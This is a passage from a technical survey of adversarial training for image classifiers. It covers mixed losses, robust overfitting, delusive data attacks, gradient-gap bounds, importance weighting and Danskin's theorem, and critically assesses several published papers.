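Yang and colleagues put a weight λ < 1 on the gap, arguing that early in training the gap discourages the model from using the features that best predict the label. Since R + λG = (1 − λ)R + λ(R + G), this is a mixed loss with λ in place of α. With λ = 0.5, they got higher test accuracy than ordinary augmentation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 and ImageNet, even when they doubled the ordinary method's batch size to match the amount of data. Their target was the clean loss throughout, and they improved it by training on a different loss. However,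 crops and rotations are much milder than attacks, so the result is weak evidence about the best α for adversarial training.

### Why the minimisers differ

Suppose θ* minimises R and the losses are smooth there. Then ∇R(θ*) = 0, so the gradient of the mixed loss at θ* is α∇G(θ*). Unless the gap also happens to be stationary at θ*, moving away from θ* lowers the mixed loss. For a small budget the minimiser moves by about

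−αε H⁻¹ ∇_θ E[ ‖∇_x ℓ‖_* ],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ*, assumed invertible.

A larger α never improves the clean loss at the optimum. Take an exact attack and two shares α < β, with exact minimisers θ_α and θ_β. Each minimiser is at least as good as the other on its own loss:

R(θ_α) + αG(θ_α) ≤ R(θ_β) + αG(θ_β),

R(θ_β) + βG(θ_β) ≤ R(θ_α) + βG(θ_α).

Adding the two lines gives G(θ_β) ≤ G(θ_α), and the first line then gives R(θ_α) ≤ R(θ_β). Adding (1 − β)G to both sides of the second line gives the opposite order for the robust loss, R_adv(θ_β) ≤ R_adv(θ_α).

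*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a data model that makes the difference easy to see. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has mean y, and many weak features have mean ηy, all with independent normal noise. As an example, we can set η = 0.01, the noise variance to 1 and the number of weak features to 10,000, and let an attacker move every feature by ε = 0.02.

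The most accurate classifier on clean data weights each feature by its mean. The weak features together carry as much information as the strong one, and the classifier gets 92.1% of clean examples right. But the attacker can turn a mean of 0.01 into −0.01, so the weak features point to the wrong label and accuracy falls to 49.4%. The most robust linear classifier ignores the weak features and gets 84.1% of examples right on clean data and 83.6% under attack. For the mixed 0–1 loss with α = 0.3, the best linear classifier gives the weak features a small weight and gets about 88% right on clean data and 77% under attack.

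A single model minimises R, R_α and R_adv if it reaches the lowest possible loss at every point within ε of every example. Researchers dispute whether real data allow such a model. According to Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, an early proof that robustness must reduce accuracy used a perturbation budget so large that perturbed examples from different classes overlapped. Later researchers replied that the usual budgets on real datasets are too small for such an overlap, and that the lost accuracy may be a side effect of the training method. Even if some classifier could be both robust and accurate, a particular network trained with a particular loss may still face the trade-off.

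### Bounding the clean loss from shifted data

So far, the training examples came from D and the attack moved them. Now suppose someone tampered with the training set before training, so that it follows another distribution D̂. Tao and colleagues call this a delusive attack. The labels remain correct, but small changes to the inputs cause a normally trained model to do badly on clean data.

Adversarial training offers some protection. If W_∞(D, D̂) ≤ ε, Tao and colleagues prove that for every θ

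R(θ; D) ≤ R_adv(θ; D̂),

where the left side is the clean loss on the original data and the right side is the robust loss on the shifted data with budget ε. The proof is short. Distance is symmetric, so D lies in the W_∞ ball of radius ε around D̂, and the robust loss on D̂ is the largest expected loss over that ball. In terms of single examples, the original input is one of the points that the inner maximisation searches when it starts from the shifted one.

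In the model with one strong feature, a delusive attacker with ε = 0.02 can change the mean of every weak feature from 0.01y to −0.01y. The best ordinary classifier for the shifted data gives the weak features negative weights and classifies 50% of the original examples correctly. The best robust linear classifier for the same data gives them zero weight and classifies 84.1% correctly. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast on an "unlearnable" dataset, which is perturbed to spoil ordinary training. Accuracy on clean samples was 10.05% after ordinary training on this dataset and 86.89% after adversarial training.

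The bound can fail if the budget is smaller than the shift, and it stays valid but becomes loose if the budget is much larger. Even with a matching budget, minimising an upper bound on R is different from minimising R, and the robust classifier's 84.1% is below the 92.1% possible on the original data.

The bound also does not cover robustness on the original data. Bounding R_adv(θ; D) at budget ε would require the robust loss on D̂ at budget 2ε, because the tampering can move an input by up to ε and the attacker at test time can move it by another ε. Tao, Feng and colleagues later challenged adversarial training as a defence against tampered training data in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*

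### Robust overfitting

In practice, training minimises an average over n examples,

(1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x_i + δ, y_i).

For a θ chosen in advance, this is an unbiased estimate of R_adv(θ). For the θ that training has chosen because it makes the average small, the estimate is usually too low. Attacking the same images more often does not help much. If N images each have M random perturbations, the variance of the estimated gap has one part that shrinks like 1/(NM) and another, due to differences between images, that shrinks only like 1/N. (Yang and colleagues give only the first part, because their calculation treats the clean images as fixed.)

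In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a network that makes no errors on the training images misclassifies about 4% of the test images. In an adversarial training run that Tian reproduces, the error under attack fell almost to zero on the training set but was still 51.4% on the test set. Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which the test error under attack reaches its lowest point partway through training and then rises while the training error keeps falling.

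Theory gives some reason to expect a large gap between training and test error. *Does Order Matter* (2026) recounts that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple data models, and that its generalisation bounds must depend on the dimension unless the data have extra structure. These results do not explain why test error gets worse late in training.

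Robust overfitting has many proposed explanations, including sharp minima, labels that no longer fit the perturbed images, and memorisation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links it to ordinary overfitting because in both, the model suddenly becomes very confident on certain training examples, and hindering this reduced both kinds of overfitting. Some of the explanations conflict. Tian and Mao point out that one account attributes robust overfitting to fitting the examples with high adversarial loss, while another attributes it to fitting those with low adversarial loss. The remedies so far have cut robust test error by only a few percent, which Tian and Mao take as a sign that there may be several causes.

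### Does the induced distribution become harder to learn?

For an exact attack, R_adv(θ) is the ordinary expected loss on D_θ, so robust overfitting might be related to D_θ itself. To test this, Tian and Mao retrained on checkpoint-perturbed CIFAR-10 images in what they call an induced distribution experiment. They also ran it on three other datasets, each time training the new network until it made no errors on the perturbed training images.

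| Dataset | Checkpoints compared | Test error of the new network | Robust overfitting in the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80th and 120th | 3.6% → 23.89% | Set in over the same period |
| CIFAR-100 | 80th and 120th | 19% → 48.99% | Set in over the same period |
| Reduced ImageNet (10 classes) | 20th and 60th | 21.65% → 38.52% | Set in earlier than on CIFAR |
| MNIST | Throughout training | Stayed low | None |

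On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the new network's test error, and decreasing it raised both.

The error rose in every version, but the exact size of the jump is uncertain. Tian's thesis gives the later CIFAR-10 figure as 27.68%, while a separate set of learning curves in the thesis shows 11.38% after 80 epochs (passes through the training data) and 24.89% after 200.

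Tian and Mao attribute the rise to what they call local dispersion. Take an input x, add two independent random displacements ρ and ρ′ from within the budget, and attack both versions. The local dispersion is the expected squared distance between the results:

γ_θ(x, y) = E[ ‖A_θ(x + ρ, y) − A_θ(x + ρ′, y)‖² ].

If the dispersion is small, nearby inputs stay close together after the attack, so a perturbed test image should lie close to perturbed training images that resemble it. A large dispersion means the attack scatters nearby inputs. Tian and Mao estimated the dispersion from 250 pairs of displacements per image. It rose during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and fell on MNIST. Over the same period on CIFAR, test error rose while the perturbations became smaller and their directions spread out.

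They support this with a bound. Let f be a loss function that changes by at most K per unit of Euclidean distance in x and never exceeds B, let d be the input dimension, and let γ̄ be the expected dispersion. With probability at least 1 − τ over n examples from D_θ, the average of f on the sample differs from its expectation by at most

(2/√n) · [ K√γ̄ + K√d·ε + B( √(½ log(1/τ)) + 1 ) ].

The bound does not explain the experiments because it holds for a single f fixed before the sample is drawn, and the new network in each experiment depends on the sample. For a fixed f, Hoeffding's inequality gives the smaller bound B√(log(2/τ)/(2n)), which does not depend on dispersion.

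Tian's thesis states a version that holds for all networks at once, but the proof wrongly exchanges a supremum and an expectation. The result would give an error of order 1/√n across all bounded functions with slope at most K, but in high dimensions the worst error over these functions generally shrinks much more slowly.

The correlation does not show whether dispersion causes overfitting or overfitting causes dispersion. Tian and Mao suggest that the decision boundary grows more complicated as the model memorises perturbed training data, and that this scatters the perturbations, in which case overfitting would cause the dispersion, at least at first. A change in the learning rate could also cause both. Other CIFAR-10 runs in the thesis cut the learning rate at epoch 100, and if these runs did the same, the cut fell between checkpoints 80 and 120, where the jump occurs.

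Another problem with the design is that Tian and Mao treat the perturbed training and test sets as samples from the same distribution, even though the checkpoint model was trained only on the training images. Once that model has overfitted, its attack may act differently on the two sets, and the new network would then face a mismatch between training and test data as well as a harder distribution. Training and testing the new network on perturbed images that were not used to train the checkpoint model would separate the two effects.

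The 2025 version of the study, *Adversarial Training May Induce Deteriorating Distributions* (Tian and Mao), still attributes the harder distributions to dispersion, but describes their link to robust overfitting only as a correlation. Tian's thesis adds another possible cause, the sign function in PGD, which can turn a tiny change in the parameters into a large change in the perturbation.

### How the robust loss varies with the sample

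For a fixed model, the robust losses on fresh examples are independent, so the central limit theorem applies to their average. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error of that accuracy is half a percentage point. Minimising over models makes the average loss harder to analyse, because the best model changes with the sample.

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved central limit theorems for the minimised value. They allow every measurable classifier, including ones that output probabilities, and take the loss to be one minus the probability of the right label. The attacker pays for distance, as in the scheme of Sinha and colleagues, and cannot change labels. Let V be the lowest robust risk that any classifier can reach on D, net of the attacker's costs, and let V_n be the same quantity computed on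 n independent examples. Then

√n ( V_n − E[V_n] ) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Var[ g(x, y) ].

The function g solves the dual of the attacker's transport problem and measures how V changes when probability is added at (x, y). The theorem requires g to be unique, which Kim and Kwon prove for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, except in a degenerate case.

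The theorem also requires a smooth enough penalty on distance, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. This excludes standard adversarial training, which puts a hard cap on distance. Kim and Kwon show why with three points in the plane, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each from a different class and each with probability 1/3. Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical moves, and ε = 1. The attacker can move all three points to the origin, where the best classifier can only guess, so the risk is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further left, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the risk drops to 1/3. Because of such jumps, the risk can vary erratically from sample to sample.

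The theorem centres V_n on its expectation instead of on V. For each fixed classifier, the sample risk equals the population risk on average, but picking the lowest sample risk favours classifiers whose sample risk happens to be below their population risk. Hence E[V_n] ≤ V, and the theorem does not give the size of the difference. Kim and Kwon's second theorem is centred on a population value, but it requires adding smooth random noise to the data, so it describes the robust risk of the blurred distribution.

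Quadrupling the data halves the random variation of V_n around its mean, whatever the dimension. The guarantee for the fitted classifier is much weaker. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, Kim and Kwon bound its expected excess robust risk by a constant times n^{−1/d}. Halving this bound takes 8 times as much data in 3 dimensions, 1,024 times as much in 10, and an infeasible 2^3,072 times as much in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. If the data lie near a set of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d in the rate. The bound is a worst case over all classifiers, so a neural network may do far better. However, close agreement between the values of V_n on different samples would not show that V_n is close to V.

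## Bounding the gap between clean and adversarial gradients

Let c be the clean gradient and a the expected gradient at the attacked points. A mixed batch's gradient has bias α(a − c) relative to the gradient of the clean loss and, if the attack is exact, (1 − α)(c − a) relative to that of the robust loss. A bound on the size of a − c therefore bounds both biases.

### From moved inputs to changed gradients

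Suppose that the parameter gradient changes by at most L_θx per unit of input movement:

‖∇_θ ℓ(θ; x′, y) − ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x, y)‖ ≤ L_θx ‖x′ − x‖ for all x, x′ and y.

Take any coupling of D and D_θ that keeps the labels. Since c averages the gradient over D and a averages it over D_θ,

‖a − c‖ = ‖E[ ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x′, y) − ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]‖ ≤ L_θx E‖x′ − x‖.

The left side is the same for every coupling, so we can choose the coupling with the smallest average distance. That distance is W_1(D, D_θ), which is at most ε. Hence

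‖a − c‖ ≤ L_θx W_1(D, D_θ) ≤ L_θx ε.

The bias of the mixed batch is therefore at most αL_θxε against R and at most (1 − α)L_θxε against R_adv. The exact lengths of these biases are α‖a − c‖ and (1 − α)‖a − c‖. They add up to ‖a − c‖, so at a given θ, changing α only changes how this fixed gap is divided between them. With the share of about 0.23 that Kurakin and colleagues used, about 23% of the gap would be bias against the clean loss and about 77% would be bias against the robust loss.

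For logistic regression, the constant has a simple bound. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−yθ·x)), and its gradient with respect to θ is −ypx, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Changing x affects this gradient directly and through p, and differentiating with respect to x gives L_θx ≤ 1 + ¼‖θ‖‖x‖ in the Euclidean norm. If θ has length 4 and no input is longer than 10, the constant is at most 11, and an attack with ε = 0.1 can change the expected gradient by at most 1.1.

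The bound depends only on how far each example moves, not on the direction, so it can be very loose. In the maximum norm, the worst perturbation for this model is −yε·sign(θ). With p held fixed, it adds pε·sign(θ) to the gradient of every example. These terms all point the same way, so they add up over the batch and push the weights towards zero. Random noise of the same length adds terms that mostly cancel, but the bound is the same for both.

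The bound also depends on the norm used to define L_θx. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) defines it with input distances in the same norm as the budget, as the bound above requires. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses Euclidean distances with a maximum-norm budget. A perturbation that moves each of d pixel values by ε has Euclidean length √d·ε, so with the second paper's constant the bound becomes L_θx√d·ε. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that length is 1.74, compared with 0.03 in the maximum norm.

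### When the constant is huge or does not exist

In a deep network, L_θx can grow exponentially with depth. For example, if each of 18 linear layers can double the length of its input, the derivative of the output with respect to the first layer's weights can change 2^17 = 131,072 times as fast as the input. Real networks may stay far below this because the directions that successive layers stretch most need not line up, but a guaranteed bound must still cover the worst case.

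For a network of ReLU units, no finite constant exists. A single unit with output v·max{0, x + b} shows why. Its derivative with respect to b is 0 when x is below −b and v when x is above it, so two inputs on either side of −b can be arbitrarily close and still have derivatives that differ by v. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothness assumption holds for activations such as the sigmoid and fails for ReLU. Wang and colleagues keep the assumption and cite proofs that the loss of very large networks is "semi-smooth", but those proofs concern how the loss responds to changes in the weights, while L_θx describes the response to changes in the input.

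The average gradient can still change only slightly when the pointwise constant is infinite. Suppose x has a probability density of at most ρ. Only inputs within ε of −b can cross the kink, and they make up at most 2ρε of the data. The jumps therefore change the average derivative by at most 2ρε|v|, which shrinks with ε. Training depends on this average, which can be measured.

### Measuring the gap on batches

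We can measure the gap by holding θ fixed, drawing a batch of clean examples and attacking each one. We then average the parameter gradients over the clean versions and, separately, over the attacked versions, treating the attacked inputs as fixed data. The difference between the averages, Δ, is an unbiased estimate of a − c. Because both averages use the same examples, much of their sampling noise is shared and cancels. Dropout and batch normalisation should run in the same mode both times, or the difference will include their effects.

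The length of Δ overstates the gap, because noise adds to the squared length:

E‖Δ‖² = ‖a − c‖² + V/B,

where B is the batch size and V is the total variance, over all parameters, of the difference for one example. If the true gap is 0.5 and V = 64, a batch of 128 gives an expected squared length of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which suggests a gap of about 0.87. One remedy is to compute Δ on two independent batches and take the inner product of the results. Its expectation is exactly ‖a − c‖².

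Dividing the measured gap by the average distance the inputs moved gives an effective slope for this θ and this attack. Apart from noise, this slope can't exceed L_θx. It is often more useful than L_θx, but it gives no guarantee for the next θ.

The norm partly determines how quickly the measurement goes out of date. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) analyze a linear classifier whose weight vector has length at least θ_min. With a Euclidean budget, changing the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ moves each attacked input by at most (ε/θ_min)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. No such limit holds with a maximum-norm budget, because the attacked input jumps when a weight changes sign, as in the one-parameter classifier. The adversarial gradient can jump too, by up to 2εL_θx according to the bound of Liu and colleagues.

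Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, measured clean and adversarial gradients on the same batches throughout training. They also computed a third gradient, on adversarial inputs with adversarially perturbed weights (a method called AWP). For each batch they combined the three, with coefficients that sum to 1 and may be negative, to improve the model's margin on the adversarial examples. To see what the combined gradient g did for the clean loss, they projected it onto the clean gradient:

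⟨g, c⟩ / ‖c‖².

A value of 1 means a small step along −g lowers the clean loss as much as a clean step with the same learning rate would. A negative value means the step raises the clean loss.

The coefficient on the clean gradient was negative for most batches from the start of training, and soon for nearly all of them. The projection usually stayed positive anyway, because the adversarial gradients overlapped with the clean one so much that subtracting some of the clean gradient still left a step that lowered the clean loss. The projection turned negative mainly late in training, when the coefficients were least constrained.

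With that much freedom, a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 59.23% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 56.48% for AWP alone. Its clean accuracy fell from 82.62% to 79.77%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.07% to 49.96%. Moving further from the clean gradient therefore helped against PGD, the kind of attack used in training, but not against AutoAttack, which is stronger.

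### The gradient-conflict measure

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, summarise the difference between the two gradients in one number:

μ = ‖c‖ ‖a‖ (1 − cos(c, a)).

They interpret a small μ as a sign that both losses have nearly converged and that their gradients agree. Writing out the cosine shows how μ relates to the gap:

μ = ‖c‖‖a‖ − ⟨c, a⟩ = ½‖a − c‖² − ½(‖a‖ − ‖c‖)² ≤ ½‖a − c‖².

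Combining this with the Lipschitz bound gives μ ≤ ½L_θx²ε², so if the gap grows in proportion to ε, the conflict grows at most in proportion to ε².

The inequality bounds the gap only from below, by √(2μ), so a large μ implies a large gap, but the gap can also be large when μ is zero. For example, if a = 3c, the gradients are parallel and μ is zero, but the gap is twice the length of c. At a minimum of the clean loss, c vanishes, so μ is zero and the gap is the length of a.

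"Conflict" is also a strong word for what μ measures. Two gradients of length 1 at an angle of 60° give μ = 0.5, although a small gradient descent step on either loss lowers both. Such a step on one loss raises the other only when the cosine between the gradients is negative. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2025) uses "gradient conflict" differently, to mean a clash between classifying correctly and treating clean and perturbed inputs alike.

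The theorem of Xue and colleagues states that μ is of order ε² for a Euclidean budget and of order d²ε² for a maximum-norm budget, where d is the number of input values. Their proof approximates the adversarial gradient by c + Hδ, where δ is the perturbation and H is the matrix of derivatives of c with respect to the input. This gives

μ ≤ ½‖Hδ‖² ≤ ½λ_max‖δ‖²,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH. In the Euclidean case, ‖δ‖² is at most ε². In the maximum norm, each of the d coordinates contributes at most ε², so ‖δ‖² is at most dε². Xue and colleagues use the weaker bound d²ε², and Xue and colleagues kept it in the version they presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2025. The factor d is enough. For CIFAR-10, d² makes the bound 3,072 times larger than it needs to be.

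The theorem holds λ_max fixed, but λ_max depends on θ, and training with a different budget leads to a different θ. Quadratic growth across separately trained models therefore needs to be tested.

Xue and colleagues tested it with logistic regression on MNIST ones and twos at 32 × 32 pixels. They trained for 20 epochs with α = 0.5 and maximum-norm budgets ε from 0.05 to 0.3. The inner maximisation has an exact solution here, so a weak attack could not distort the results. They found that μ grew almost quadratically with ε.

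A direct calculation agrees with this. For one example, c and a are multiples of x and x′, so

μ = p p′ ( ‖x‖‖x′‖ − ⟨x, x′⟩ ) ≤ ½ p p′ d ε²,

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the wrong label before and after the attack. With d = 1,024, the factor ½dε² rises from 1.28 at ε = 0.05 to 46.08 at ε = 0.3, or 36-fold. Departures from a quadratic come from p and p′, which also change with the budget. The calculation needs no Taylor approximation and again gives d, not d².

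Clean and adversarial accuracy both fell as ε and μ rose, which Xue and colleagues take as evidence that conflict harms the model. But a larger budget would lower both accuracies even if conflict did no harm, because it makes the task harder and moves the minimiser of the mixed loss away from that of the clean loss.

They also argue that conflict between the gradients can trap training at poor solutions, giving the example a = −c, where the equally weighted gradient is zero. But the gradients also point in opposite directions at every good compromise between the two losses. At a minimiser of the mixed loss, (1 − α)c + αa = 0, so unless both gradients vanish, their cosine is −1 and μ is as large as gradients of those lengths allow. No small step from there lowers both losses to first order. Rearranging gives c = −α(a − c), so the clean gradient there has length α‖a − c‖, which is at most αL_θxε.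 The same quantity appears as an error floor in convergence bounds for the clean loss.

Xue and colleagues tracked μ while training two sizes of residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their update rule adjusts the mixture according to the angle between the gradients, and it gave a lower μ than α = 0.5 or α = 1. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller network and ε = 8/255, their model classified 86.59% of clean images correctly, compared with 82.39% for α = 0.5. Under PGD, the accuracies were 74.42% and 47.03%, respectively.

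The PGD figure probably greatly overstates the model's robustness. Under AutoAttack, the same model's accuracy was only 35.17%, so PGD had missed many successful perturbations. The PGD-trained model of Ye and colleagues, which has a different architecture, fell only from 53.41% under PGD to 49.12% under AutoAttack. Against a targeted attack with a Euclidean budget of 1, the conflict-aware model's accuracy was 26.1%, slightly below the mixture's 27.6%.

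Xue and colleagues also ran Square, an attack that uses no gradients, to check that their method doesn't merely hide useful gradients from the attacker. Their model did better than the mixture, but a network with no adversarial training got 70.3% of images right, more than the mixture's 68.1%. An attack that leaves an undefended network this accurate is too weak to settle the question, so there is little evidence that a lower μ brings more robustness.

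### Undoing the shift with importance weights

Instead of accepting the gap, one can reweight the attacked examples to remove it. In September 2026, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this idea. They start with a distribution π of random perturbed inputs around x, the distance distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−k‖x′ − x‖²). The attack then favours points with a high loss:

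p_θ(x′ | x, y) = π(x′ | x) exp( sℓ(θ; x′, y) ) / M(x, y), where M(x, y) = E_π[ exp(sℓ) ].

The number s sets the attack's strength, and M makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dong and colleagues' entropy term led to the same exponential form, but with a hard limit on distance instead of the Gaussian penalty used here.

The target is the average loss under π, or noise loss, rather than the clean or robust loss. Zhang and colleagues want the model to remain correct with high probability when a random draw from π replaces the input. When the model is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most ½, so the loss is at least ln 2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of error is then at most the noise loss divided by ln 2. Their theorem gives a bound of this kind in terms of a divergence between distributions.

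For a single clean input, the exact importance weight is π/p_θ = M·exp(−sℓ). Applying it to samples from the attack gives

E_{p_θ}[ M exp(−sℓ) ∇_θ ℓ ] = ∫ π(x′ | x) ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x′, y) dx′ = E_π[ ∇_θ ℓ ].

The exponentials cancel, so the weights remove the entire adversarial shift. Suppose π gives equal probability to two points with losses 0.5 and 2.5, and s = 1. The attack picks the high-loss point 88% of the time, which raises the average loss from 1.5 to 2.26. Applying the weights returns the average to 1.5.

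With exact weights, the method would have the same expected gradient as training on random noise, and sampling that noise doesn't require running an attack. Sampling high-loss points might still make the estimate less noisy, because those points often have large gradients, but it would not make the target more adversarial.

Nobody can compute M for a real network, but this doesn't matter when each image has several perturbations, because dividing each weight by the sum of the weights cancels M. The estimate then converges to E_π[∇_θ ℓ] as the number of perturbations grows. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues instead draw one perturbation for each image in a batch and normalise across the batch. M differs from image to image, so it doesn't cancel. Images with many high-loss points nearby have a large M and therefore get too little weight.

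They also replace s in the weights with a smaller number β, because otherwise the weights of hard images come close to zero. Write M_t for E_π[exp(tℓ)] and p_t for the attack distribution with strength t. For one image, the expected weighted gradient is

E_{p_s}[ exp(−βℓ) ∇_θ ℓ ] = (M_{s−β} / M_s) · E_{p_{s−β}}[ ∇_θ ℓ ].

Averaging over images and dividing by the average weight gives Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 7. As the batch grows, the estimate converges to the average gradient under an attack of strength s − β, with the clean distribution reweighted by M_{s−β}/M_s. The weights weaken the attack on each image and change how much each image counts.

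| Weight on an attacked example | Distribution around each image | Relative weight of each image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full attack, p_s | 1 |
| exp(−βℓ), with 0 < β < s | Weaker attack, p_{s−β} | M_{s−β}/M_s, lower for vulnerable images |
| exp(−sℓ) | Random noise, π | 1/M_s, lower still for vulnerable images |
| M_s exp(−sℓ) | Random noise, π | 1 |

Because the relative weights depend on θ, the limit for 0 < β ≤ s is the gradient of a population loss only if one holds those weights fixed while differentiating. Without weights, the loss is the average over D of (1/s) ln M_s, because differentiating this expression gives the average gradient under p_s. For the two points above, this loss equals 1.93, between the mean loss of 1.5 and the maximum of 2.5.

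The experiments used s = 0.42 and β = 0.001, so they were very close to the unweighted case. If the losses of two examples differ by 5, their weights differ by half a percent. With β = s, the weights would differ by a factor of 8.

The sampler is also a problem. It uses Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with random noise. With a step size of 0.3, sampling the intended density requires noise with a standard deviation of about √(2 × 0.3) = 0.77. Zhang and colleagues used 0.001, so their draws should cluster near the peak of the density, and their method resembles the attack by Sinha and colleagues, which penalizes distance. Exact samples would have been useless too, because with their k of 0.3, moving a pixel across its whole range lowers the density by only 26%, so π is nearly uniform over pixel values. The theorems assume exact samples, so they do not apply to these runs.

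Zhang and colleagues compared their method with seven other forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested each model on 100 random perturbations per image at four scales, and their method scored highest at every scale, on both datasets and with both networks. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robustness to random perturbations, scale 0.2 |
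|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 77.03 |
| | Probabilistic, unweighted | 82.96 | 32.15 | 79.81 |
| | Probabilistic, weighted | 82.44 | 32.53 | 80.62 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55 | 24.04 | 58.99 |
| | Probabilistic, unweighted | 50.17 | 16.92 | 63.98 |
| | Probabilistic, weighted | 49.95 | 17.26 | 67.12 |

(Some scores in the last column exceed the clean accuracy, presumably because they leave out images that the model already gets wrong.)

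Compared with PGD training, the method has lower worst-case accuracy but is more robust to random perturbations, as expected from its target. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the weights, citing the rise from 63.98% to 67.12% on CIFAR-100. The weights are so close to equal that they probably didn't cause a three-point difference, and the results have no error bars. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the weighted version scored 59.78% and the unweighted version 59.83%. Variation between training runs could explain both differences.

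The comparison also lacks a model trained directly on random noise, which would be the simplest way to get an unbiased gradient for the noise loss.

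## Checking the gradient against the robust loss

If the attack alters every example in a batch (α = 1), the expected batch gradient is a, and its bias relative to the robust loss R_adv is a − r. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this bias is zero. These conditions can fail because several perturbations of an input tie for the highest loss, or because the attack doesn't find any perturbation with the highest loss.

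### The derivative that training leaves out

The parameters θ affect the loss on the induced distribution both through the model and through the attack. If the attacked input x′ = A_θ(x, y) changes smoothly with θ, the chain rule gives

∇_θ E_{D_θ}[ℓ] = E[ ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x′, y) ] + E[ Jᵀ ∇_x ℓ(θ; x′, y) ],

where J is the matrix of derivatives of x′ with respect to θ, and ∇_θ ℓ on the right treats x′ as fixed. The first expectation is a, which training computes. The other, the movement term, is the change in loss that comes from the data moving, and training ignores it.

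For an exact attack with a unique maximiser, the movement term is zero, so ignoring it does no harm and a = r. If x′ lies strictly inside the budget, ∇_x ℓ is zero there. If x′ is on the edge of a maximum-norm budget, every coordinate with a non-zero derivative is at its limit and stays there when θ changes slightly, while the coordinates that can still move have a derivative of zero.

An attack that stops before reaching the maximum loss can give training the wrong gradient. Take the loss ℓ = θx′ − ½x′² with θ = 2, a clean input at 0 and a perturbation budget of 3. The loss is highest at x′ = θ = 2, so the robust loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ = 2. An attack that takes one gradient step of size ½ from 0 stops at x′ = θ/2 = 1, where training computes ∂ℓ/∂θ = x′ = 1. The movement term is the slope of the loss at x′, which is 1, times the rate at which x′ changes with θ, which is ½. Including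 it would raise the gradient to 1.5, which is still below the robust loss's gradient of 2.

Differentiating through a weak attack would give the correct gradient of the loss on D_θ, but not of the robust loss R_adv, so it does not remove the bias relative to R_adv.

### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, does not require the attack to change smoothly with θ. For one example, let φ(θ) be the highest loss within the budget, and suppose that ∇_θ ℓ exists and is continuous in θ and x′ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h:

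φ′(θ; h) = max over maximisers x* of ⟨h, ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x*, y)⟩.

This slope is one-sided. It describes what happens to φ on moving from θ to θ + th for small positive t.

The slope is at least this large because any maximiser x* at θ is still an allowed input after the step. So φ(θ + th) is at least ℓ(θ + th; x*, y), which is φ(θ) + t⟨h, ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x*, y)⟩ to first order. Conversely, any maximiser at θ + th was already an allowed input before the step, so φ rises by no more than the loss at that input does. As t shrinks, these inputs can only accumulate at maximisers for θ, which gives the matching upper bound.

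If the maximiser x* is unique, the formula is linear in h, so φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x*, y). If the maximiser is unique for almost every example and the gradients are bounded, averaging over D gives a = r.

### What goes wrong with several maximisers

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in their appendix, that if the gradient at any one maximiser is non-zero, stepping against it lowers the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (2023).

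The mistake is in the sign of the step. Let u be the gradient at the chosen maximiser. Setting h = u correctly gives φ′(θ; u) ≥ ‖u‖², so stepping along u raises the loss. The proof's conclusion that stepping against u lowers the loss doesn't follow, because φ can have a kink where maximisers tie, and the loss may then rise in both directions. The conclusion would follow if φ were differentiable, since slopes in opposite directions would then differ only in sign.

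In the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, Cevher (2023), one of Latorre's co-authors, shows this with |θ|, which is the maximum of θx′ over x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, every x′ in this range attains the maximum. Choosing x′ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but stepping against it increases |θ|. No other step would reduce |θ| either, because θ = 0 is already the minimum.

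With two parameters, a step against the gradient at a maximiser can raise the robust loss even when a step in another direction would lower it. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with parameter gradients u = (1, 1) and v = (−2, 1). By Danskin's formula, the slope of the robust loss in any direction is the larger of the slopes at the two perturbations in that direction.

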